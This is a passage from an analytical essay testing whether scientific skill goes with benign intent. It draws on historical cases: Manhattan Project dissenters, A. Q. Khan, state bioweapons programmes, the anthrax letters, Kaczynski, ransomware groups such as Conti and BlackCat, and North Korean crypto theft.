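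The physicist John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, called Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. Rotblat asked himself why others whose main motive had been fear of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers.

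He regarded all these people as the minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were untroubled and content to let others decide how their work would be used. He was writing four decades later, had made the opposite choice himself, and could not have known the private thoughts of thousands of colleagues. But his impression is consistent with the fact that hardly anybody left.

The authorities also limited the influence of Joseph Rotblat, the one scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Security officers showed his superior, James Chadwick, a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted the accusations because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons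 for leaving. Colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his example could not prompt them to reconsider their own work.

More scientists dissented than left the project. Lise Meitner, one of the physicists who first explained nuclear fission, refused an invitation to join, so she is not counted among those who left. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition never reached President Truman, and by then the scientists had no control over the weapon they had helped to make.

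### Khan's sales of nuclear technology

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, developed nuclear technology for his country and later spread it well beyond Pakistan. He had a doctorate from the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, and in the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a company that supplied a European uranium enrichment project. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He returned home with secret designs and soon headed the laboratory that produced the uranium for Pakistan's bombs.

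Patriotism and resentment help explain why A. Q. Khan worked on Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In a 1979 letter to *Der Spiegel*, he attacked the Americans and the British for acting as if they had a divine right to guard the world's nuclear weapons. Pakistan rewarded him with medals, fame and a laboratory named after him.

From the late 1980s Khan and his business partners also sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya alone paid them tens of millions of dollars. In February 2004, after Libya had given up its weapons programme and handed over evidence, Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took sole responsibility. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later said he had taken the blame for others. The army very likely knew something about shipments from one of the country's most closely guarded laboratories, but how much it approved is still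 disputed.

Nobody has shown that Khan wanted any of his customers to explode a bomb. He may have believed that Muslim countries deserved the same weapons as the West, but that would not explain his sale to North Korea. Money and status could explain all three sales. He was highly skilled and indifferent to the results, so a search for people who want mass death would have missed him.

### Whether capable states hold back

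Governments have also given up weapons that their scientists knew how to make. Britain ended its offensive biological programme in the 1950s, and the United States did so in 1969, after lobbying by scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990.

These decisions made the world safer, but they also served the governments' interests. Nixon's advisers judged that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might help poorer countries catch up. South Africa's white government faced fewer foreign threats after the Cold War and expected to hand over power. Ending a programme also leaves skilled people without an employer. In 2002 Daan Goosen, who had run Project Coast's biological laboratory, offered the FBI a collection of its bacterial strains in return for $5 million and US residence permits for himself and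 a group of associates. The FBI declined.

Use has been much rarer than possession, at least for nuclear weapons. Ten countries, including South Africa, have had them for a total of about 500 country-years, and only the United States has used them in war, in August 1945. Since there have been no uses since then, the earlier rule of thumb (three divided by the exposure) gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent per country per year. At that limit, today's nine nuclear powers would together carry out a nuclear attack about once every 20 years. Eight decades without an attack therefore do not show that the danger is small. The evidence is weaker still because the same crises affected several countries at once, so the country-years are hardly independent.

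The record for chemical weapons is worse. They have killed thousands of people since 1993, even though a treaty bans them and they are generally thought to have little military use, according to *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath 2026), an appeal on behalf of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by 2014. But President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons to stay in power, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026). FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the OPCW has gathered evidence of Russia's possible use of choking and riot-control agents in Ukraine.

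Fear of retaliation explains much of this pattern. Nazi Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked, but never used them in battle, probably because it believed the Allies had them too. Yet it murdered millions of defenceless people, many of them with gas. Japan used disease against China, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and Kurdish villagers, and Assad used them against rebel areas in Syria. None of these victims could retaliate in kind, and neither could Japan when the United States dropped atomic bombs on it in 1945.

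Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why states refrain from using nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although neither opponent had any. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral norm against first use also restrained American leaders.

The claim that skilled organisations have better intentions than unskilled ones is hard to defend. Germany and Japan could build nuclear weapons today and do not, while North Korea, with a far poorer economy, has built them. Skill does not seem to predict the choice in either direction. When capable states have held back, their alliances, their opponents and their beliefs about what is permissible explain the decision better than their scientific skill does.

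### Accusations about current programmes

The US State Department publishes a yearly assessment of how well countries keep their arms control promises. The April 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, covers 2024. The department uses "violation" where it has reached a conclusion and "compliance concern" where the facts or the law are uncertain. It made adverse judgements about four countries under the Biological Weapons Convention.

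| Country | Judgement | Main grounds made public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation: has an offensive programme | Incomplete account of the Soviet programme; renovation of Soviet-era military sites |
| North Korea | Violation: has an offensive programme | Ability to produce agents; no declaration since 1990 |
| China | Concern | Military research on toxins; no sign that it eliminated a programme that ran until at least the late 1980s |
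| Iran | Concern | Research that could support either public health or weapons |

The department believes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. If so, some institutions that recruited scientists in Alibek's time are still doing similar work and have probably replaced the staff who retired.

The accused governments object. In 2021 Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, dismissed that year's edition as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, also complained that the 2020 edition offered little evidence, though its criticism mainly concerned nuclear agreements. The State Department keeps some of its findings in secret annexes, so the public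 cannot check them. It also assesses its own government, which it finds fully compliant. The false American claims about Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 invasion are a good reason for caution.

Russia has countered with accusations of its own. In October 2026 a foreign ministry official alleged that Ukrainian laboratories had developed components of biological weapons with the Pentagon's support, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Russia had made similar claims in June, the Kyiv Post reported, shortly after the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, published *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). She described American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries and warned that those in Ukraine might be at risk in the war. Funding a laboratory that handles dangerous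 pathogens is not evidence of a weapon. DisinfoWatch, a Canadian project that tracks disinformation, finds no credible public evidence of an American-backed weapons programme in Ukraine, and notes that the United Nations said in 2022 that it knew of none.

The accusation against Russia is stronger than the one against Ukraine. Russia inherited a vast biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, whereas the charge against Ukraine rests on treating disease surveillance as weapons work. But the judgement about Russia's programme today still depends on secret intelligence.

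The State Department believes that Iran could turn legitimate research into a weapon if its leaders asked, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. The same experiments could therefore serve a vaccine or a future weapon, and an Iranian microbiologist doing them might not know which.

### When harm is the institution's purpose

One way to judge whether a weapons scientist's intent was benign is to ask whether the work could have succeeded without hurting anyone. A deterrent succeeds when nobody uses it, and Rotblat would have been content with a bomb that stayed in storage and kept Hitler from using his. The poisons that van Rensburg described would have been useful only if they killed someone, and Unit 731's experiments killed people whether or not they led to a weapon. Scientists who knew this and continued did not have benign intent, even if they felt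 patriotic.

By this test, the Soviet scientists look worse than their own explanation suggests. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Soviet leaders could have wanted one for retaliation, but the work made little sense as a way to prevent war. Someone as senior as Alibek knew enough to notice this, but a technician who had heard only about vaccines did not, and could have had good intentions throughout.

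Rotblat's untroubled majority are the hardest to classify. They did not aim to hurt anyone, so strictly speaking their intent was benign. But they gave their skill to whoever was in charge and accepted the results, so their own intentions had almost no effect on the outcome. The same is true of Khan, who let his customers decide how to use what he sold. Predicting what such people will help bring about requires knowing what their employers or buyers want.

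Even scientists who care why a weapon is built can lose control of that purpose, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did once there was no German bomb to deter. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, spent the rest of his career on medical physics, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. But he was not an absolute pacifist, and 40 years after leaving he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

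## Lone attackers and insiders with scientific training

Joseph Rotblat decided for himself to stop working on a weapon. A few doctors and scientists have used their skills to hurt people without orders from a leader or government. Amodei's claim is mainly about such attackers, who are unusual even among lone attackers.

### Crude plots with narrow aims

START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarises an analysis of 458 events between 1990 and 2011 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) agents. Lone actors, together with small cells that had no link to a larger group, made up 14 per cent of the perpetrators. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found their plots cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of terrorist organisations. Pinson said that these perpetrators "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".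 Their motives also tended to be narrower and more personal. At most 18 per cent of the attacks by lone actors and cells involved people with a religious ideology, compared with 56 per cent of the organisations' events.

Of the events involving loners and cells, 51 per cent ended in an actual attack, against 42 per cent for organisations. This doesn't necessarily mean that people are more effective alone. Loners and cells account for only about 64 of the 458 events (14 per cent), so the nine-point gap could be due to chance. The database also probably misses more of the loners' failures, because a lone plotter who gives up leaves fewer traces than a group that does.

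Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors seem to fit their ambitions to their abilities. If so, a small plot is weak evidence that the attacker wanted to do little harm, since someone who would have liked to kill thousands may have settled for frightening a town. Gaining more ability might also make the same person want to do more harm.

### Doctors and laboratory workers

START's comparison does not separate trained loners from untrained ones. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, recorded training where he could in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, last revised February 2001). He looked for every case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent, and confirmed 180 outside state programmes.

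| Perpetrators' training | Terrorist cases | Criminal cases | Unclear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or scientific | 4 | 17 | 2 | 23 |
| None known | 6 | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| Unknown | 17 | 15 | 89 | 121 |

Of the 59 cases with enough information, 23 (39 per cent) involved someone with medical or scientific training. Carus thinks 91 of the unknown cases, all anthrax threats, were probably the work of people without technical expertise, and including them lowers the share to 15 per cent. Sixteen of all 180 cases (9 per cent) involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. Most of the cases were American, and physicians make up well under 1 per cent of American adults.

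Carus studied a kind of crime that is hard to commit without training, so his cases don't show that doctors are more murderous than other people. In the 36 cases without any known expertise, the perpetrators obtained an agent in six at most and used one only once. Eight of those cases were attempts at extortion. The only extortionist who actually had an agent was Michael Just, who held a doctorate in microbiology and was convicted in 1996.

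All the lone perpetrators whose motives Carus could classify were criminals rather than terrorists. Most of those with scientific training had private quarrels. Richard Schmidt, a Louisiana gastroenterologist, received a 50-year prison sentence for infecting a former lover with HIV. Debora Green, an oncologist in Kansas, pleaded no contest to murdering two of her children by arson and to trying to kill her husband with a toxin. Both had the skill and the malice, but neither seems to have been interested in killing strangers.

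In April 1966, police arrested Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor and bacteriologist, over a series of typhoid and dysentery infections among his colleagues, patients and relatives. Prosecutors charged him with infecting 66 people. According to Carus, Suzuki first told police that he had been testing a theory and later said he wanted revenge on the seniority system in Japanese medicine. He was unpaid, and he believed that people at Chiba University Hospital discriminated against him because he had not graduated from that university. Prosecutors argued that he also wanted cases for his dissertation. The hospital had discovered what he was doing more than a year before his arrest and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. An official inquiry began only after an anonymous tip.

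A trial court acquitted Suzuki in 1973, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 1976 and sentenced him to six years. Japan's supreme court upheld the sentence in 1982.

In 1996, Diane Thompson, a hospital laboratory worker in Dallas, deliberately infected colleagues with a bacterium that causes dysentery. She had earlier made her boyfriend ill and, according to investigators, tampered with his hospital tests to hide the cause from his doctors. A jury convicted her of five assaults and of falsifying records, and she was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

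Carus left out health workers who kill patients with drugs that have ordinary medical uses, a choice he admits was arbitrary. He thinks there are a significant number of such cases. They include some of the deadliest people in this subject. Arnfinn Nesset, who ran a Norwegian nursing home, was convicted of 22 murders in 1983. An official inquiry found that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, had killed 215 patients over 23 years. Neither man used a dangerous technology, so their cases are weak evidence about who might release a plague, but they show that years of medical training and a respected career do not always stop someone from killing on a large scale.

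### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. After a seven-year investigation that considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the letters and acted alone.

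Ivins had a doctorate in microbiology from the University of Cincinnati. From 1980 he worked on anthrax at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, the army's main biodefence laboratory, and he published more than 50 papers on the subject. Investigators used genetic tests to trace the spores in the letters to a flask he had created and kept. Just before each mailing he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night, which was unusual for him, and he could not give investigators a convincing reason.

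In the Justice Department's view, Ivins sent the anthrax letters to save his career. The anthrax vaccine he had worked on for two decades was failing its potency tests, and journalists and lawyers were blaming it for illnesses among Gulf War veterans. His managers were thinking of moving him to another disease. One of them recalled his answer: "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." Within months of the letters, the government had approved the vaccine and his programme had recovered. If the department is right, Ivins was motivated by the kind of career that Amodei expects to deter scientists from such attacks.

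The sender may not have wanted many deaths. Each letter either named anthrax or advised the reader to take an antibiotic, which would be strange if the sender wanted the victims to die. Carus had found that people who really possessed biological agents almost never announced it, but a sender who wanted to revive a vaccine programme would need the public to know about the attack. The sender still accepted a serious risk of killing people, but that is probably different from the wish for mass death that Amodei has in mind.

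The case against Ivins never went to trial because he killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. Investigators had earlier spent several years wrongly suspecting Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute, until they established that he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was stored. The government paid Hatfill a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

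At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the laboratory evidence. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's conclusion about the flask. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently, and its data did not rule out other sources. The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. It did not assess the circumstantial evidence in the Justice Department's case, which includes his hours, his emails and his habit of driving long distances to post packages under false names.

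Whether the Justice Department was right about Ivins matters little for the relation between skill and malice, because any other culprit would very probably also have been a trained person with access to the strain, or someone helped by such a person. The FBI found the strain in only 18 laboratories, 15 of them American, and believed that few people could have prepared the spores. Doubts about Ivins's guilt matter much more for any lesson drawn from his personal history.

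### Warning signs at the laboratory

Ivins's history included many warning signs. In 2000 he wrote to a former colleague about his "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts". He stole another colleague's password and read her email. In March 2001 he wrote that a therapist had wanted to have him jailed. In 2008 a different therapist told a court that his psychiatrist had called him homicidal, that he had plotted revenge with poison as early as 2000, and that his threats dated back to graduate school.

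A federal judge authorised a panel of nine experts to review the psychiatric records of Bruce Ivins, one of the country's leading anthrax specialists. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) reports the panel's conclusion that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance and working with dangerous pathogens. The panel also found that only his involuntary commitment to psychiatric care in 2008 had prevented a mass shooting. If that is correct, he was planning an attack that required none of his scientific training.

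A panel chaired by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff concluded that Ivins had not disclosed his illness on medical forms and that officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour, the Washington Times (2011) reported. According to a passage quoted by Good Morning America, the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had pursued it. Saathoff was struck by Ivins's ability to "lead a parallel life", according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, and people very close to Ivins still believed that he was innocent.

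The panel had its critics. Saathoff was a longtime FBI consultant, and the FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 towards the members' expenses, though he said that no agency had altered the report. In The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, the forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected that the panel had inferred Ivins's guilt partly from his psychological make-up, which most courts would not accept as evidence. She added that there have been too few bioterrorists for a reliable profile. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists either.

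The panel also worked in hindsight, studying one man whom the FBI already considered guilty. It did not study laboratory workers with similar histories who never hurt anyone, so its findings don't show how often such a history leads to violence. But its criticism of his employer, the army, does not depend on his guilt, because the army let a man with a record of threats work with anthrax when nobody put the facts together.

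### Why the usual filters miss insiders

Long training, a career to protect and the need for helpers all work poorly as filters on an insider.

An insider's access to a dangerous agent may remove the hardest step in an attack. Suppose an attacker must obtain the agent, prepare it and use it without being caught. Two equally skilled and malicious microbiologists might have the same chance of managing the last two steps. If the one outside the laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining the agent and the one inside already has it, the insider is 100 times as likely to succeed. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the anthrax investigation used the same reasoning. Once investigators believed that the spores came from one flask, they could set aside hundreds of capable scientists who had never been near it.

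An insider also does not need helpers, who might refuse. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit scientists, buy property and keep dozens of people quiet, while Ivins, if he was guilty, used equipment his employer had bought for vaccine research.

Screening can also miss a grievance that develops years later. The troubles that the Justice Department thinks drove Ivins to attack arose about 20 years after he joined the laboratory, and Suzuki's resentment grew out of his job. But Ivins's therapist said his threats went back to graduate school, so his case doesn't show that a good-natured scientist went bad. An old disposition may have needed a professional crisis to bring it out, and a check before or during that crisis might have found warning signs.

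Trust then makes it easier to explain away an insider's suspicious behavior. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, the FBI had seen his emails to a radical preacher and judged that they fitted his research. Suzuki's hospital protected itself, and Thompson could alter the tests that might have exposed her. As a leading authority on anthrax, Ivins supplied samples to the investigators looking for the sender, and he suggested that two of his closest friends might be responsible.

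After the Fort Hood shooting, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied whether anyone could have foreseen such an attack. *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says* (Aftergood, 2012) reported that the board found no reliable way to predict which individuals will turn violent and recommended working on prevention and mitigation. This finding can be reconciled with the verdict of the panel that reviewed Ivins's case, because an employer can decide that someone with a record of threats should not handle anthrax without predicting that the person will attack. Like any scheme that vets laboratory workers, such a rule also excludes harmless people and may discourage staff from seeking treatment.

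In a 2014 study, Ackerman and colleagues ranked the non-state actors most likely to pose a chemical or biological threat to the United States over the following decade. Jihadist groups dominated the rankings, but lone disgruntled people also stood out, especially technicians and scientists with inside access. Disgruntled scientists were much more prominent as a biological threat than as a chemical one. This fits Danzig's view that biological work depends more than chemical work on hands-on experience, which makes a skilled microbiologist harder to replace.

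The ranking combined the researchers' own analysis, statistical models and the judgement of outside experts. The statistical models covered only organisations, so the finding about lone scientists depends on human judgement. Because the judges all knew about the anthrax letters, the ranking is not independent evidence that such attacks are likely. Ten years passed without another fatal biological attack by an American scientist, as far as anyone knows, but such attacks are so rare that this was always the most likely outcome.

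### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan in 1967 and taught at Berkeley until he resigned in 1969. Two years later he moved to a cabin in Montana. Without a laboratory or inside access, he mailed or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23, in what he saw as a campaign against industrial society.

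Ted Kaczynski's training as a mathematician was of little use in making his bombs, which were simple and home-made. A carpenter would have been just as well prepared to build them. He was, however, patient and very careful about leaving evidence. Early on, FBI profilers suggested a man of above-average intelligence with links to universities. In the 1980s the bureau gave more weight to a different profile, based on the bombs themselves, of a manual worker in the aircraft industry. Statistics on the education of bombers that relied on this second profile would have misclassified him.

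Kaczynski was caught because he wanted people to read his work. *The Washington Post* published his 35,000-word essay in September 1995, and his brother David recognised the ideas and the phrasing. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and received a life sentence.

Graduate school did not screen out Theodore Kaczynski, and by the time he began his attacks he had no career to restrain him. The court-appointed psychiatrist Sally Johnson quoted autobiographical writings in which he dated his decision to kill to 1966, while he was a doctoral student. He finished the degree the following year, gave up his career in 1969, and waited until 1978 to send his first bomb.

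Kaczynski and the sender of the anthrax letters, the two best-known exceptions to Amodei's rule, killed eight people between them. Many mass shooters with no scientific training have killed more in a few minutes. The two cases are good evidence that a highly trained person can be violent, persistent and hard to catch, but not that such a person, working alone, has ever come close to killing thousands or has seriously tried.

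### Recent accusations

In newer cases, it matters whether a court has reached a verdict and on which charges. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who had studied medicine in China, alleging that he was preparing a toxin for a terrorist attack. They also said he was in touch with a handler abroad, so by their account he was part of a network rather than a typical lone attacker.

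In June 2025 American prosecutors charged a Chinese plant scientist at the University of Michigan over smuggling a crop fungus that they called a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism. She pleaded guilty that November to smuggling and to making false statements. The prosecutor acknowledged in court that he had no evidence of evil intent, and the judge sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail. Her case therefore does not belong in a count of malicious scientists, despite the original headlines.

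## Why skill and malice meet so often in cybercrime

Seth Carus found only one extortionist since 1900 who really had a biological agent, whereas extortion by computer is an industry. Its main tool is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. One group, BlackCat, attacked an estimated 1,000 or more victims worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2026). Courts, investigators and leaks have revealed how several of these groups work, so cybercrime gives much better evidence than biological attacks do about how skilled people behave when they can make money from their skills.

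Cybercrime cases can help show the conditions in which skilled people turn to crime. They can't show whether skilled people are more or less malicious than others, because nobody knows how many unskilled people would have joined in if they could.

### Conti's payroll

Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups, and most of its members spoke Russian. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, read more than 168,000 messages from 463 aliases and traced the payments mentioned in them. Conti had managers, recruiters, programmers and negotiators. One manager, who used the name mango, sent his boss this list of his staff and their monthly pay:

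| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |

Average pay at Conti was about $1,800 a month, probably close to what a Russian programmer could earn legally at the time. Large sums went to leaders and the hackers who carried out the attacks. Gray and colleagues traced $1.2 million to one senior manager. They found $77.9 million in income and $31.2 million in expenses, but their figures are incomplete. The tracing firm Chainalysis put Conti's income at $180 million for 2021 alone.

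Some of Conti's staff didn't know whom they were working for. Its recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites. When new employees asked why their pay came in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name the company, managers lied or gave vague answers. One recruiter told a developer that the firm tested security "for big clients", then admitted that it also wrote hacking tools and spam bots.

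Kevin Kelly expects helpers to resist a harmful project, but most of Conti's helpers had jobs that gave them little to object to. A programmer who fixed bugs, for example, never had to decide whether to extort anyone. An affiliate did publish the group's training material in August 2021, but apparently out of grievance, and the leak that exposed the whole organisation was a response to the war in Ukraine.

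### Skill for rent

Conti, BlackCat and many other groups sold ransomware as a service. The operators write the software and run the website where victims pay. Affiliates break into companies, use the software and share the ransom with the operators. Access brokers sell access to networks they have already broken into. In 17 Conti payments where Gray and colleagues could see the split, Conti kept between 5 and 40 per cent, most often 20.

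This division of labour lets people take part with only some of the skills that an attack requires. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to commit extortion, and an attack requires three skills, such as writing the software, breaking in and laundering the money. One in ten of these people has each skill, and having one skill doesn't affect the chance of having another. Only 10 people could carry out the whole attack alone. If they can trade with one another, the 2,710 people with at least one skill can all take part, even though nobody has become more skilled or more malicious.

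Criminals had therefore found a way to combine one person's skill with another's motive before AI models could supply any of the skill. But sellers in such a market must be willing to commit a crime, and they can turn customers away. The ransomware group Play, for example, doesn't offer its tools openly. Someone who downloads an open-weight AI model doesn't need a criminal's approval.

### Why the usual restraints fail

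Amodei expects a good career to deter a virologist from mass murder. But a hacker puts his career at little risk if he lives in a country that won't extradite him. Russia's constitution, for example, forbids the extradition of its citizens. The United States offered $10 million in 2022 for information about Conti's members, and in 2023 it joined Britain in sanctioning seven people from the overlapping Trickbot group by name, but neither measure can bring a suspect to court if he stays at home. A Trickbot developer known as ffx faced an American court because he was in South Korea, which extradited him. Russia doesn't always protect its hackers, though, and it arrested members of another group, REvil, in January 2022.

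Suppose a hacker in Russia would lose $400,000 in future earnings from legal work if he went to prison, and he puts the chance of that at one in 200. His expected loss is $2,000, about a month's pay at Conti.

The risk is low even where the police are willing to act. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*, Americans reported more than $20 billion in losses to cybercrime last year, while the department's specialist section has won just over 180 convictions since 2020. That is about 28 convictions a year, or one for every $700 million lost. This ratio understates the risk, because other prosecutors and countries also convict cybercriminals.

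Learning to hack can take years, but this filters out few criminals because people can learn the skills in ordinary jobs. Companies pay network administrators to run the systems that ransomware gangs attack, and pay penetration testers to break into them and report the weaknesses. A hacker can also practise alone at home, without a laboratory or a supervisor, and try again the next day if he fails. The victim is usually a distant company, so people who would never threaten anyone in person may find the crime easier to commit.

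### Incident responders who became extortionists

Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the cybersecurity company Sygnia, helping businesses recover from attacks. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for another company, DigitalMint, where they negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In 2023 the three became BlackCat affiliates and attacked American companies themselves. Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* lists five targets. The three demanded about $10 million from a medical device company, $5 million from a doctor's office, $1 million from an engineering firm, $300,000 from a drone manufacturer and an unspecified sum from a pharmaceutical firm. Only the device company paid, and it paid about $1.27 million.

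Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in late 2025. The Justice Department said Goldberg had tried to flee and the FBI tracked him through 10 countries. Both pleaded guilty that December to conspiring to obstruct commerce by extortion, which carries up to 20 years, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. On 1 May 2026 a judge sentenced each of them to four years.

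Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July. While negotiating for five ransomware victims, he also sold BlackCat their confidential bargaining positions, including their insurance limits. The authorities seized $10 million in assets from him. Information Age reported that neither employer was accused of wrongdoing.

All three had careers to lose and lived in a country that prosecutes hackers. But after the 20 per cent they had agreed to give BlackCat's administrators, the one ransom payment came to about $339,000 each. If a man would lose $2 million in earnings and freedom by being arrested, the crime is profitable on average as long as the chance of arrest is below 17 per cent. Someone who spends his working day watching gangs collect ransoms might easily believe the chance is that low.

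These three offenders show how little a credential reveals about a particular person, though in a country with more than a million cybersecurity workers they don't show that the profession is dishonest. Any scheme that gave people access to dangerous tools because of their security work would probably have accepted all three. Their skill was also narrower than their job titles suggest, since they rented ransomware from BlackCat. Martino's most profitable crime seems to have required a position of trust and hardly any technical ability.

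### North Korea's selected students

North Korea trains skilled people for cybercrime instead of waiting for them to turn to it. The security company Recorded Future (2023) describes special schools for gifted children that reportedly send their top 100 computer science students to a military university. The best then continue their studies in China and Russia. These students show talent long before anyone could know their intentions, and the state later decides how they will use it.

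North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the 11-government Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Chainalysis estimates that they stole $2 billion in the whole of 2025, about 59 per cent of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year (Garcia, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, 2025).

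In late October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, for the theft, which is thought to be the largest of its kind (The Korea Times, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026). By 23 November the American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion (Justice Department, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). The hackers were still laundering other stolen funds when Greig (2026) described the recovery effort in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*.

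TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts North Korea's crypto thefts for 2026 at $7.4 billion. The Binance theft makes up about 85 per cent of that, and a $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit makes up about the same share of the nine-month figure for 2025. Because each total comes mostly from one theft, the totals are a poor guide to how many skilled hackers the country has.

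Even state hackers can lack a particular skill. In March 2024 North Korean programmers probably working undercover at Munchables, an online game, stole $62.5 million. They did not know how to launder the money quickly and returned almost all of it the next day. Governments as well as freelancers use the market in criminal tools. Since 2025 another North Korean unit has rented ransomware from Qilin, a Russian criminal group, and used it against an American healthcare provider.

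The 11 governments say that the stolen money helps pay for North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. A hacker who has never worked on a weapon can help fund a nuclear programme this way, whether or not he supports it.

### What extortionists leave alone

Several ransomware groups have said that they spare hospitals. REvil announced a ban on attacking healthcare and schools, and LockBit claimed a "negative attitude" to people who encrypt medical institutions' files. Conti had such a rule too. When one of its hackers attacked a sports treatment centre, he defended the attack by arguing that the centre had no resuscitation unit and was insured, but one of the main developers told him that healthcare was off limits.

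Ransomware groups' rules against attacking hospitals were unreliable. Conti attacked Ireland's health service, and a LockBit affiliate attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, after which LockBit apologised and gave the hospital a free decryption key. When the FBI disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, its administrator encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. North Korean hackers extorted five American hospitals and medical providers in 2021 and 2022, forcing some to cancel appointments. These groups often accepted that patients would suffer, though they apparently didn't want them to.

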